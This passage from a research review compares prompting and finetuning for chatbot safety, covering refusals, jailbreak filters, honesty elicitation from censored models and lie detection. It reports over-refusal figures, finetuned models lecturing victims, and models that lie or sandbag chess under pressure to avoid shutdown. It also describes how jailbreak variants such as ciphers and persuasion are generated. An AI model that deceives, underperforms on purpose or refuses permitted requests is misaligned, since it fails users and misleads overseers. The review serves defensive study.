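Meade and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the ten examples. Random examples, redrawn for each message, produced 68.3% safe replies, compared with 71.2% for keyword retrieval and 77.6% for embedding retrieval. So about half of the improvement over the bare model came from including any safe replies in the prompt, and the rest came from choosing examples similar to the message. An instruction to be helpful and harmless, with no examples, produced only 62.1% safe replies.

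The nine-point benefit from adaptive selection is large compared with its benefit in the experiments on other tasks. But this case was easy for it, because every conversation in the pool ended with the same kind of reply. Retrieval could not pick a similar conversation with the wrong kind of reply, as it could from the cleaning company's pool, which mixed refusals with ordinary answers.

The model also seems to have learned something fairly shallow from the examples. When the researchers shuffled the safe replies among the ten retrieved conversations, so that many answered the wrong message, the model's share of safe replies did not fall. The order of the examples also made little difference. Even a pool of ten conversations, which meant the same ten were used every time, reduced toxicity substantially.

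Human annotators also preferred the prompted model. They compared OPT-30B, prompted with ten retrieved examples, to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot of the same size that Meta built by finetuning OPT on dialogue, including safe replies. On 150 DiaSafety messages, they found the prompted model more constructive 62% of the time and BlenderBot 3 11% of the time; the rest were ties. However, the annotators often disagreed with each other, especially about which reply was more coherent.

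These tests measure toxicity, which is only part of what the cleaning company needs. In one sample, a person asked whether anyone else wanted to die but lacked the motivation. OPT-6.7B with retrieved examples began its reply by saying it's good to have a reason to live and ended with "I feel like I am a burden." A poison helpline would reject that reply, but a toxicity classifier might well pass it.

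### Whether three examples can replace alignment training

Developers usually turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant by finetuning it on instructions and human preferences. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argued that a short prompt could achieve much of the same effect.

The researchers first measured what the finetuning had changed. Llama-2-7B-chat, a finetuned model, wrote replies to 1,000 instructions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same instruction and the reply so far, then checked where it ranked the finetuned model's chosen token. That token ranked first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry".

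Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training mainly teaches a style of answering, which examples in the prompt could teach instead. Their method, URIAL, puts the same instructions and three worked examples before every question. Each example answer welcomes the question, lists the main points and closes with a friendly summary that includes any safety warnings. With this prompt, the base models Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat the versions their developers had finetuned on the team's own test set of 1,000 instructions, which included safety questions.

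The 77.7% match rate is weaker evidence about safety than it looks. At each position, the base model was given the finetuned model's preceding words, so it never had to start the reply itself. If its first choice matched 77.7% of the time at every position, independently, it would reproduce the first ten tokens of a reply only 8% of the time (0.777¹⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most at the start. A refusal also depends on very few words. If "cannot" is one of the tokens that differ, one model may refuse a dangerous request and the other comply, even if they agree on nearly everything else.

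Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, which asks a question and then a follow-up, with GPT-4 scoring each answer from 1 to 10:

| Model | URIAL, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Finetuned, first answer | Finetuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 6.61 | 7.37 | 7.03 |
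| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 5.86 | 7.31 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.84 | 4.65 | 8.29 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 5.09 | 8.96 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 5.04 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

URIAL roughly tied with finetuning on Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, two models Lin and colleagues had used. On the newer Llama models and GPT-4, it trailed finetuning by more than two points on average. Its first answers were about as good as before, but developers had become better at finetuning.

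The follow-up scores were especially low, and Zhao and colleagues suspected this was because none of URIAL's examples contained a follow-up. When they added one to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Adding three more two-part conversations raised it to 6.71, still below the finetuned version's 7.73. The cleaning company should therefore include some longer exchanges, such as one in which a customer asks how to remove limescale and then asks what happens if they add bleach.

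Part of URIAL's success came from its decoding settings rather than its examples. Lin and colleagues set the model to always choose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. With these settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Leaving out URIAL's written instructions made no clear difference. A finetuned model did about equally well whatever the decoding settings, which is an advantage for a developer who wants varied replies.

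The official finetuned models were trained on far more than three examples, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Zhao and colleagues also compared the two methods using the same question-and-answer pairs, from three up to 4,000. With high-quality pairs, the scores for first answers were almost identical. Finetuning was clearly better on follow-ups, where the prompted models did worse than a base model with no examples. Prompting also stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples.

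The quality of the example answers mattered a lot. When the researchers moved each answer in URIAL to the wrong question, Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score fell from 6.95 to 5.69, and with six examples it fell from 7.81 to 2.13. Swapping replies did no harm in Meade and colleagues' experiment, probably because their retrieved conversations were so alike that almost any of the replies would fit. URIAL's questions differ widely, so a model that copies the mismatch will give irrelevant answers.

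Zhao and colleagues built the six-example prompt by adding examples one at a time, looking for those that raised the MT-Bench score. Three additions increased Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81. Some of this gain may be luck, because they used the same benchmark to choose the examples and to measure the result. MT-Bench measures general helpfulness, so a prompt that does well on it could still be a poor substitute for safety training.

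### Refusing kindly, by prompt and by finetuning

A more recent comparison, *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026), concerns almost exactly what the cleaning company wants, which is to refuse a dangerous request while helping the person who made it. It covers suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence. Its four-part replies draw on established methods such as psychological first aid. Each reply declines warmly, suggests a small step to calm or help the person, points to outside support and ends with encouragement.

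The researchers tried two ways of getting such replies from Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model. The first was a long system prompt, text that the software places before every conversation. It sets out the four parts, lists a psychological method and helplines for each area, and contains instructions to reflect the person's own situation and to answer educational questions normally.

The second was supervised finetuning with LoRA on 7,019 dangerous requests paired with example replies. The team wrote 14 replies, so each was used for about 500 requests on average. Since Qwen 3.5 writes out its reasoning before it answers, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, generated reasoning leading from each request to its reply. Training covered both the reasoning and the reply, without a system prompt.

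A larger Qwen model then judged replies to 500 new requests, 100 from each area:

| Version | Refuses | Uses a psychological method (1–5) | Points to outside help | Fits the person's situation (1–5) | Overall (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain prompt | 90.6% | 3.38 | 64.8% | 3.90 | 71.9 |
| Original model, PsychoSafe prompt | 96.0% | 4.56 | 95.2% | 4.52 | 92.0 |
| Finetuned model, plain prompt | 100.0% | 3.86 | 99.8% | 3.37 | 82.7 |

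The overall score averages the four measures after converting each rating to a scale from 0 to 1. The PsychoSafe prompt's lead over finetuning on this score comes entirely from the two rated measures, where it gains 7.2 points for fitting the situation and 4.4 for psychological method. It loses 1.0 point for refusals and 1.2 for outside help, which are both yes-or-no measures.

Barmina and colleagues read the finetuned model's weaker replies and found that many were a generic crisis message. Some treated factual or harmless questions as emergencies, and others lectured a victim or witness as if that person were planning the crime. These errors make the perfect refusal rate less impressive, because the model may have refused some requests that deserved an answer.

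The training data largely explains this behaviour. It has only 14 replies for 7,019 requests, so a model can lower its loss by learning the 14 texts and roughly when to use each. Nothing in the data shows how to adapt a reply to one person. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well finetuning could work with a different reply for every request.

Barmina and colleagues say their prompt includes two examples for each area, but the version printed in their appendix has none. The prompt's instructions also ask for much of what the judge rewards. For instance, the prompt lists helplines and tells the model to mention them, so the model will do well on pointing to outside help. The comparison is therefore between detailed instructions and finetuning, and it can't show how well examples alone would work.

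The judge's scores are also open to some doubt. Two people rated 50 of the replies and agreed closely on whether a reply refused and whether it pointed to help. They agreed only weakly on the two rated measures, with kappa values of 0.20 and 0.29, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge also gave higher scores than either person. None of the 50 replies came from the finetuned model, so no one checked the judge's lower scores for that model. The examples of generic crisis messages suggest that the drop in relevance is real, but its size is uncertain.

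### Conflicting results on two refusal tests

Barmina and colleagues next measured harmful compliance with SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests in 44 categories. They removed 37 that were also in the training data, leaving 403, and tested 19 altered versions of each, including slang, ciphers, translations and persuasive arguments:

| Version | Complies, original wording | Complies, altered versions |
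|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain prompt | 13.2% | 25.4% |
| Original model, PsychoSafe prompt | 13.6% | 19.0% |
| Finetuned model, plain prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Finetuning reduced compliance with harmful requests far more than prompting did. The PsychoSafe prompt made no difference to requests in their original wording, but it helped against persuasion: when a logical argument accompanied the request, compliance fell from 59.3% with no system prompt to 46.2% with the PsychoSafe prompt. Across all prompts, the finetuned model complied with only nine of 22,971 altered requests, and those nine replies were garbled or partly translated, with no useful harmful content.

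To check for over-refusal, the researchers added XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording:

| Version | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no system prompt | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.3 |
| Original model, plain prompt | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.5 |
| Original model, PsychoSafe prompt | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.5 |
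| Finetuned model, no system prompt | 17.0% | 3.6% | 0.8 |
| Finetuned model, PsychoSafe prompt | 26.5% | 9.2% | 0.7 |

The last column, which is not in the original study, measures how well each version tells the two kinds of request apart:

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses both kinds of request equally often has a d′ of zero. A model that only becomes more cautious about all requests keeps the same d′, at least if its suspicion of each kind follows a normal curve.

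By this measure, the PsychoSafe prompt did not help the model distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. Compared with the plain prompt, it made the model refuse about 31 more of the 200 unsafe requests and 29 more of the 250 harmless ones. The result was worse on a second model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where the PsychoSafe prompt raised refusals of unsafe requests from 62.5% to 67.0% but nearly doubled over-refusal, from 14.4% to 27.6%, and d′ fell from 1.4 to 1.0. Over-refusal rose even though the prompt includes an instruction to answer educational questions normally. This supports the case for showing a model examples of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, along with answers to them, which the printed prompt does not do.

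The finetuned model's results are harder to explain. It complied with none of the requests on SORRY-Bench but refused only 17% of the unsafe requests on XSTest. Barmina and colleagues suggest that XSTest falls outside the five areas in the training data, but most of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories presumably do too.

The scoring may explain part of the contradiction. The SORRY-Bench judge checked whether a reply fulfilled the request, while a different and fairly small model classified each XSTest reply as compliance, partial refusal or refusal. A supportive message that gives no dangerous information is safe by the first standard, but the second judge might classify it as compliance. If so, the finetuned model is safer than 17% suggests, and its reported over-refusal rate of 3.6% is too low. However, the one training reply that the study prints in full opens with a clear refusal, which a judge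 should recognize. Settling the question would require reading the XSTest replies.

Both methods modestly reduced general ability. Finetuning lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam from 84.4% to 80.2%. The PsychoSafe prompt did not lower the MMLU score, but it reduced the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from 62.1% with the plain prompt to 57.1%.

For the cleaning company, the study's results favour a prompt if the quality of the refusal matters most, and finetuning if customers are likely to try to argue the chatbot out of refusing. They give no reason to copy the study's finetuning data. Finetuning on a few hundred refusals that each answer a particular customer might avoid the generic messages and keep the compliance rate low, though Barmina and colleagues did not test this.

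### Getting honest answers from censored models

Honesty raises a different problem from refusal, because a model may know the truth and still say something false. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) reports real cases of this in Chinese open models. These models often refuse or make false claims when asked about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge.

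GPT-5.2 generated 80 questions on each of 12 such subjects. The researchers selected the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately and kept 90 of them for the final test. They also used GPT-4.1-mini's answers to compile over 1,500 facts that good answers might contain, and had another model check these facts. Each censored model answered every question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

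For few-shot prompting, the team first had each model answer TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from people and models. They kept the correct answers and, for each reply, put 16 of them, chosen at random, in the prompt. None of these answers concerned a censored subject.

For finetuning, Casademunt and colleagues used up to 5,000 conversations in which an assistant answers a question, honestly or not, and the user asks whether the answer was "fully honest and unbiased". The model learned to answer that follow-up question truthfully. They adapted this format from a 2025 Anthropic study that tested honesty methods on models deliberately made dishonest. This data didn't cover the censored subjects either, so neither method could teach the model the missing facts.

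| Method | Qwen3-32B, honesty score | Qwen3-32B, replies with a false claim | Qwen3-VL-8B, honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B, replies with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| 16 examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Honesty finetuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |

Few-shot prompting did best on the larger model and finetuning did best on the smaller one. The gap was about 14 points on each model, several times the reported margins of error. Few-shot examples led the smaller model to state more true facts but didn't reduce the share of replies that contained a falsehood. Finetuning raised the share of known facts in an average reply from 14.1% to 52.3%, while the examples raised it to 33.7%.

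It is unclear why the order reversed. Casademunt and colleagues point out that the smaller model may be more heavily censored or less capable. Finetuning also gave it help from a stronger model, because it trained on answers written by Qwen3-32B, whereas its few-shot examples were its own answers.

These results separate the effect of examples from that of instructions, which the PsychoSafe study could not do. On Qwen3-32B, the 16 examples gained 23 points and the best of five instructions gained 10. The pattern was the same in the older models that Meade and colleagues tested, where even random examples did better than an instruction to be harmless.

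Still, the examples may not have worked by demonstrating honesty. The honesty score also rose noticeably when the researchers filled the prompt with replies to random chat requests unrelated to truthfulness. They think most of the benefit comes from weakening the model's habit of refusing or evading, which it may have learned mainly in short conversations. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32.

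Finetuning on honesty data made the models more truthful. Finetuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also helped, but less. The gain from Alpaca almost disappeared when DeepSeek, another censored model, rewrote its answers, so some of that gain may have come from the model that wrote the original answers.

If 16 harmless exchanges can weaken a model's censorship, a prompt full of ordinary customer questions might weaken safety training in the same way. A company that wants its model to keep refusing dangerous requests should test its prompt on dangerous questions, even if every example in the prompt is harmless.

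Few-shot prompting also worked on much larger models, raising the honesty score from 15.3 to 76.9 on DeepSeek-R1, from 26.9 to 74.6 on MiniMax-M2.5 and from 27.1 to 50.5 on Qwen3.5-397B. The researchers did not finetune these models because of their size, so the two methods can be compared directly only on the two smaller models. Neither method made any model fully honest. At its best, Qwen3-32B still made a false claim in about 20% of its replies, compared with 4% for the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini.

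### Which method did better on each measure

| Measure | Prompting | Finetuning | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic replies, OPT-6.7B | 77.6% | 74.2% (79.8% with Director) | Too close to call |
| Relevance of those replies | 87.0% | 73.5% | Prompting |
| Follow-up answers, same training pairs | Below the base model | Above prompting | Finetuning |
| Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | 13.6% | 0.0% | Finetuning |
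| Unsafe requests refused, XSTest | 78.5% | 17.0% | Prompting, if the scoring is sound |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 24.0% | 3.6% | Finetuning, with the same proviso |
| Refusal fits the person's situation (1–5) | 4.52 | 3.37 | Prompting |
| Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | 66.1 | 52.0 | Prompting |
| Honesty score, Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.8 | 40.2 | Finetuning |

Finetuning tends to produce more consistent behaviour, including under pressure, while prompting tends to produce more relevant replies. Some finetuned models had been trained on narrow or repetitive replies, which may explain why they lost relevance. The prompted models kept their original weights and could still write freely about the question.

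Only Meade and colleagues tested adaptive selection against finetuning on safety. Lin and colleagues built a retrieval system with 800,000 instruction-and-answer pairs, but used it as a baseline for their fixed prompt. Zhao and colleagues searched for a single fixed set of examples, Barmina and colleagues used one prompt throughout, and Casademunt and colleagues drew their examples at random. The nine-point benefit of choosing safe replies by similarity was therefore measured only on a 2022 model with no safety training. A chatbot built on a modern assistant already refuses most dangerous requests, which leaves less for well-chosen examples to improve.

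## Prompted and finetuned filters compared on catching harm and lies

A company can add a filter instead of relying on the chatbot to refuse. The filter is a second model that reads each request before the chatbot does, or each answer before the customer does, and flags the bad ones. The cleaning company could leave its chatbot unchanged and have a filter send dangerous questions to a page about the poison helpline. The employee would still need to adapt the filter, either by putting labelled examples in its prompt or by finetuning it on them. Prompting tends to give more relevant replies, but that is no longer an advantage because a filter only has to produce a label or a score.

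### How to score a filter

Most filters give each text a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but flags more harmless messages. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1.

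F1 depends on how common harm is in the test set. Suppose a filter catches 90% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of the test messages are dangerous, its precision is 95% and its F1 is 0.92. If 1% are dangerous, as might be true of the company's real traffic, the filter correctly flags 90 of every 10,000 messages and wrongly flags 495. Precision is then 15% and F1 is 0.26, although the filter and its AUROC haven't changed.

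### One observed attack turned into a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison of prompted and finetuned filters. It tests how well a filter can learn to stop a new kind of jailbreak when the developer has seen only a few successful examples. The filter, Llama Guard 2, protected GPT-4o and two smaller open models. The test covered six families of jailbreak, each with a familiar version and an altered version that the filter had not seen.

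Both methods start by expanding the observed attacks. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, summarizes the strategy behind an example and writes new attacks that use it for other harmful purposes, with 1,000 attempts per family. Many of the attempts are poor imitations. The methods then differ:

- **Few-shot filter:** For each incoming request, the software retrieves the five nearest stored attacks and puts them in the filter's prompt.
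- **Finetuned filter:** The developer combines the 5,000 to 6,000 attacks with an equal number of harmless requests and trains the filter on them once with LoRA. The developer then sets the threshold so that the system refuses as many requests as it did before training.

Without the adjusted threshold, the finetuned filter might stop more attacks simply by flagging more of everything.

After one observed attack per family, finetuning cut the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6% and that of new variants by 93.6%. If, hypothetically, half of each kind had succeeded before, 0.2% of the familiar attacks and 3.2% of the variants would still succeed. The few-shot filter reduced the success of both kinds of attack by less than finetuning did and caused a larger rise in refusals of harmless requests, but Peng and colleagues show its results as curves and give no exact figures.

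Much of finetuning's success came from the generated data. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, 12% of attacks succeeded across the familiar and altered versions, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of generated attacks. The few-shot filter could draw on the same generated attacks but saw only five examples at a time, and the researchers did not test a prompt with hundreds.

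The test of harmless requests also favoured finetuning. The harmless requests used for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains part of the low refusal rate. The few-shot filter's five examples were all attacks, so none showed it a harmless request that looks like one.

This defence also requires someone to notice the first attack. It suits harms that build up over many conversations better than harms a single answer could cause.

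### Filters that keep learning

Later systems have automated more of this cycle. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that detects unfamiliar inputs and trains on them. Llama Guard blocked as few as 12% of jailbreaks of a kind absent from its training data. AdaptiveGuard's filter blocked all of them after a median of two updates, half as many as Llama Guard needed with the same continual training. It also kept an F1 of 85% on familiar data, versus Llama Guard's 80%.

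*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports six rounds of retraining a deployed filter with 1.7 billion parameters. When the filter fails on live traffic, the system generates pairs of harmful and harmless examples that target the failure. It then uses the current filter to find the difficult ones and concentrates training on them.

Other developers update a store of examples instead of the model's weights. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) adds missed attacks to a knowledge base, and its average detection rate reached 80.0% after 90 adversarial prompts. These systems faced different attacks, so their scores don't show which kind of update works better.

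### A new rule with five examples

A company may also need to enforce a rule that its filter hasn't learned. Suppose the cleaning company bans advice on using its products on pets and has five messages that break the rule. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of problem in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, using PaLM, an older Google model with 62 billion parameters.

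They finetuned PaLM on all but one of a set of safety rules, then gave it five random examples of the rule they had left out. Their method also found the 100 examples from the other rules that most resembled those five, and used all 105 for prompt tuning. Prompt tuning adjusts about 50,000 numbers placed in front of the input and leaves the model's own weights fixed.

The researchers repeated this for five rules in each of two tasks, judging the morality of actions and detecting toxic comments. The table averages their results across the five rules:

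| Method | Moral judgement, F1 | Toxicity, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation to the new rule | 22.9% | 0.73 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 23.9% | 0.75 |
| Full finetuning on the five | 23.4% | 0.72 |
| LoRA on the five | 25.4% | 0.79 |
| Full finetuning on the 105 | 31.5% | 0.82 |
| Prompt tuning on the 105 | 37.4% | 0.89 |

With only five examples, neither prompting nor training helped much, though LoRA did slightly better than the prompt. Adding similar older examples made a larger difference. One hundred random older examples gave an F1 of 24.2% on moral judgement, so the improvement came from using similar examples, not just from using more of them. Selecting examples by simply comparing word counts worked as well as selecting them with embeddings.

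Balashankar and colleagues considered a prompt with all 105 examples too long to be practical, so they did not test one. Models now accept longer prompts, which would make that comparison easy to run. Some of the old and new rules overlapped, as comments labelled obscene were often labelled toxic too, so the company's pet rule might gain less if nothing in the company's old data resembles it.

### Choosing examples of hate speech

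Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025) had plenty of training data for their comparison in *Learning from Disagreement*. They tested whether examples on which people disagree make better prompts for detecting sexism, hate speech and offensive language. They estimated each message's difficulty from its annotators' labels, then built prompts with ten positive and ten negative examples, using either the most difficult messages, messages of middling difficulty (which they call ambiguous), or random ones.

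The best setting, which used ambiguous examples, had an average F1 of 0.683 across six Llama and Qwen models and five datasets. Random examples averaged 0.673 or 0.675, depending on their order, and prompts without examples averaged 0.573, so most of the gain came from having any examples at all. Some of the gain came from teaching the answer format, because replies in the wrong format counted as "not toxic". Without examples, up to 84% of Qwen2.5-72B's replies were in the wrong format.

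The name "ambiguous" is also slightly misleading. The researchers chose messages near the median difficulty, which was close to zero in four of the five datasets. Annotators probably largely agreed on many of these messages, so the small advantage may come from using typical examples rather than ambiguous ones.

They also finetuned HateBERT, a much smaller model already trained on abusive text. It is an encoder, a kind of model that turns text into numbers for classification and doesn't write replies. The F1 scores are averages over the toxic and non-toxic classes:

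| Dataset | Training messages | Best prompted model | Finetuned HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDOS (sexism) | 14,000 | 0.752 | 0.831 |
| Brexit (hate speech) | 784 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| GAB (hate speech) | 22,036 | 0.713 | 0.631 |
| MD (offensive language) | 6,592 | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| SBIC (offensive language) | 35,424 | 0.803 | 0.846 |

HateBERT did better on three datasets, though only narrowly on MD. The comparison is biased towards prompting, because the middle column shows the best of 42 combinations of model and prompt, picked by their test scores. HateBERT did much worse on Brexit, which is unsurprising because the training set had only 72 hateful messages. The test set had only 18, so the size of that gap is very uncertain. GAB had far more training data, but only 9% of it was hateful, so the number of harmful examples may matter more than the total.

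### Detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie

Finetuning did much worse in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar et al., 2026), a study by researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme and their colleagues. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open models in 12 settings. They first asked a model a question neutrally to learn what it believed, then put it under pressure to say something else. For instance, a model might deliberately play chess badly after reading that it would be shut down for playing well. GPT-5 checked the suspected lies and changed about 25% of the labels.

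Gemma 3 models were finetuned with LoRA to judge whether the assistant lied in each transcript. They were trained on half of the kinds of lie and tested on both halves. On familiar kinds, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds, it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the same models with a prompt alone. Neither more training nor adding more varied lies closed the gap.

Larger models often did better without any training. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 when researchers asked it whether the assistant had lied. Size explains at least part of this advantage, since the largest Gemma model has 27 billion parameters. Attempts to finetune the Qwen model were inconclusive because there was little left to improve. The prompts contained instructions but no worked examples, so the study provides little evidence about few-shot prompting. In some settings the assistant was instructed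 to lie, which makes a lie easy to spot for anyone who can read the whole transcript.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons why training didn't carry over to new lies. A model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so training cannot teach it to report that cause. Models were indeed better at judging a transcript when asked about another AI's honesty than about their own. Some of the "lies" may also be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user without intent to mislead. And a model playing a role may temporarily hold different beliefs, which would make the labels wrong.

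In each case, a detector could score well on familiar lies by learning what they look like. The transfer results support this. Training on false claims of being unable to do one task helped detectors catch deliberately bad chess, which is a similar pretence, but training on factual lies did not help them catch lies told in role-play.

### Why training carried over in one test and failed in the other

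Peng and colleagues' new attacks were variants of families that the filter had trained on, with a thousand generated examples of each, whereas Hopkins and colleagues left whole kinds of lie out of training. Peng and colleagues did not report the equivalent test for jailbreaks, which would be to train on five families and measure success against the sixth. Llama Guard's 12% success rate against some unfamiliar attacks suggests that a filter could do badly on that test. The experiments with new safety rules also suggest this, because older training examples helped only when they resembled the new ones.

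The tasks also differ, because a jailbreak has to appear in the text the filter reads, but whether a statement is a lie depends partly on what the model believes. The lie labels were also noisy, and better labels might narrow the gap between familiar and new lies. The 0.70 to 0.75 is therefore not necessarily a limit for finetuning in general.

The cleaning company could run a similar check on its own filter by leaving all messages about one product, such as drain cleaner, out of the training set and then counting how many of the dangerous ones the filter catches. If the filter misses most of them, a high score on familiar products is weak evidence that it will work on the next product the company launches.

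### Filters that read the rules each time

Some recent filters take a written policy in the prompt, so a developer can change the rules by editing text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models finetuned to reason from whatever policy they receive. In a test with several policies at once, the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from, so finetuning had made the filter better at following a prompt. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) added ready-made policies for these filters.

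OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these policy-reading models. Its reasoning filter is too slow to read everything, so smaller classifiers select the content it checks. Smaller policy-reading filters are improving, though. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a filter with four billion parameters reaches an F1 of 88.2% on policies supplied at run time, close to the 88.8% of Gemma-4-26B.

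A written policy can also replace examples. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave models either the rules of the social network Bluesky or posts that Bluesky had already moderated. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with typical examples of each violation. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, so the two scores are effectively tied. The examples cost about three times as much because they added posts and images to the prompt.

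Using the moderated posts most similar to each new post as examples worked much worse, because models then flagged too many harmless posts. They may have done so because Bluesky had moderated all the similar examples, while the ten safe examples came from a separate collection and may not have included any harmless posts that resembled the new one.

A filter trained on fixed categories may not follow a new policy well. On the random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from reached 0.44. Shieldstral, a filter trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts and had an F1 of 0.13. Both filters are designed for chatbot conversations, so social media may be an unusually hard test for them.

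When the policy stays the same, training it into the filter can work very well. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, trained a filter for the AI company Reflection on about 167,000 records. It reads no policy and gives each text 14 scores, one for each kind of harm. They compared it with seven other models, giving Reflection's policy to those that could use one. Each model's threshold allowed it to flag at most 5% of harmless items:

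| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Best of the other models | 66.1% | 65.7% |

The usual F1 comparison hid much of this advantage. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash almost matched Iris's F1 score on requests (88.5% against 88.8%), but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. Prompted reasoning models tend to give nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold to remove false alarms also removes many correct flags. Reflection built both Iris and this test. On public tests that Reflection had adjusted to fit its policy, the best reasoning model did slightly better on average than Iris.

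A trained filter can go out of date when the policy changes. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, tested this on 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. New exemptions to the rules on hostility between men and women changed the correct labels of 20% of the posts. Lu and colleagues' own system, CaseLaw, finds the 16 most similar past cases and lets those that are similar enough vote on the label. After the change, the researchers updated the labels of the stored cases. Precision and recall, averaged over four levels of risk, changed as follows:

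| Filter | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuned model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| Few-shot prompting, examples not updated | 64.9% / 64.9% | 54.1% / 53.8% |
| CaseLaw, cases updated | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

The finetuned model's drop is about the size expected if it kept applying the old policy. A filter that gave the old label correctly 77% of the time would be right on at most about 66% of posts under the new one (0.77 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2). The comparison thus shows how a finetuned filter does when it isn't retrained, and a retrained one might have recovered. CaseLaw also depends on training, since it uses a model trained on 100,000 posts to summarize each new post before the search.

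*Class-RAG* (2024) combines the two approaches by finetuning a classifier that also reads similar harmful and harmless examples from a library. Changes to the library can take effect within minutes or hours. But in Lu and colleagues' test, Class-RAG's precision fell from 79.5% to 66.0% after the policy change, about as much as the ordinary finetuned model's. A filter that can read new examples may therefore still follow the rules it learned in training.

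## Effects outside the examples shown or trained on

Teaching a chatbot to refuse kindly may also change how it answers unrelated questions, such as how to remove a stain, or it may change only its replies to requests worded like the examples. A developer therefore needs to know which requests a new behaviour will affect, and whether that depends on using few-shot examples or finetuning.

### Using facts in ways the examples never showed

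Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, the same invented facts either through finetuning or all together in its prompt. The facts used nonsense words, so they couldn't have appeared in its pretraining data. For example, one fact was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model was tested on whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp. Another test required the model to combine "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" to conclude that all troff are yomp.

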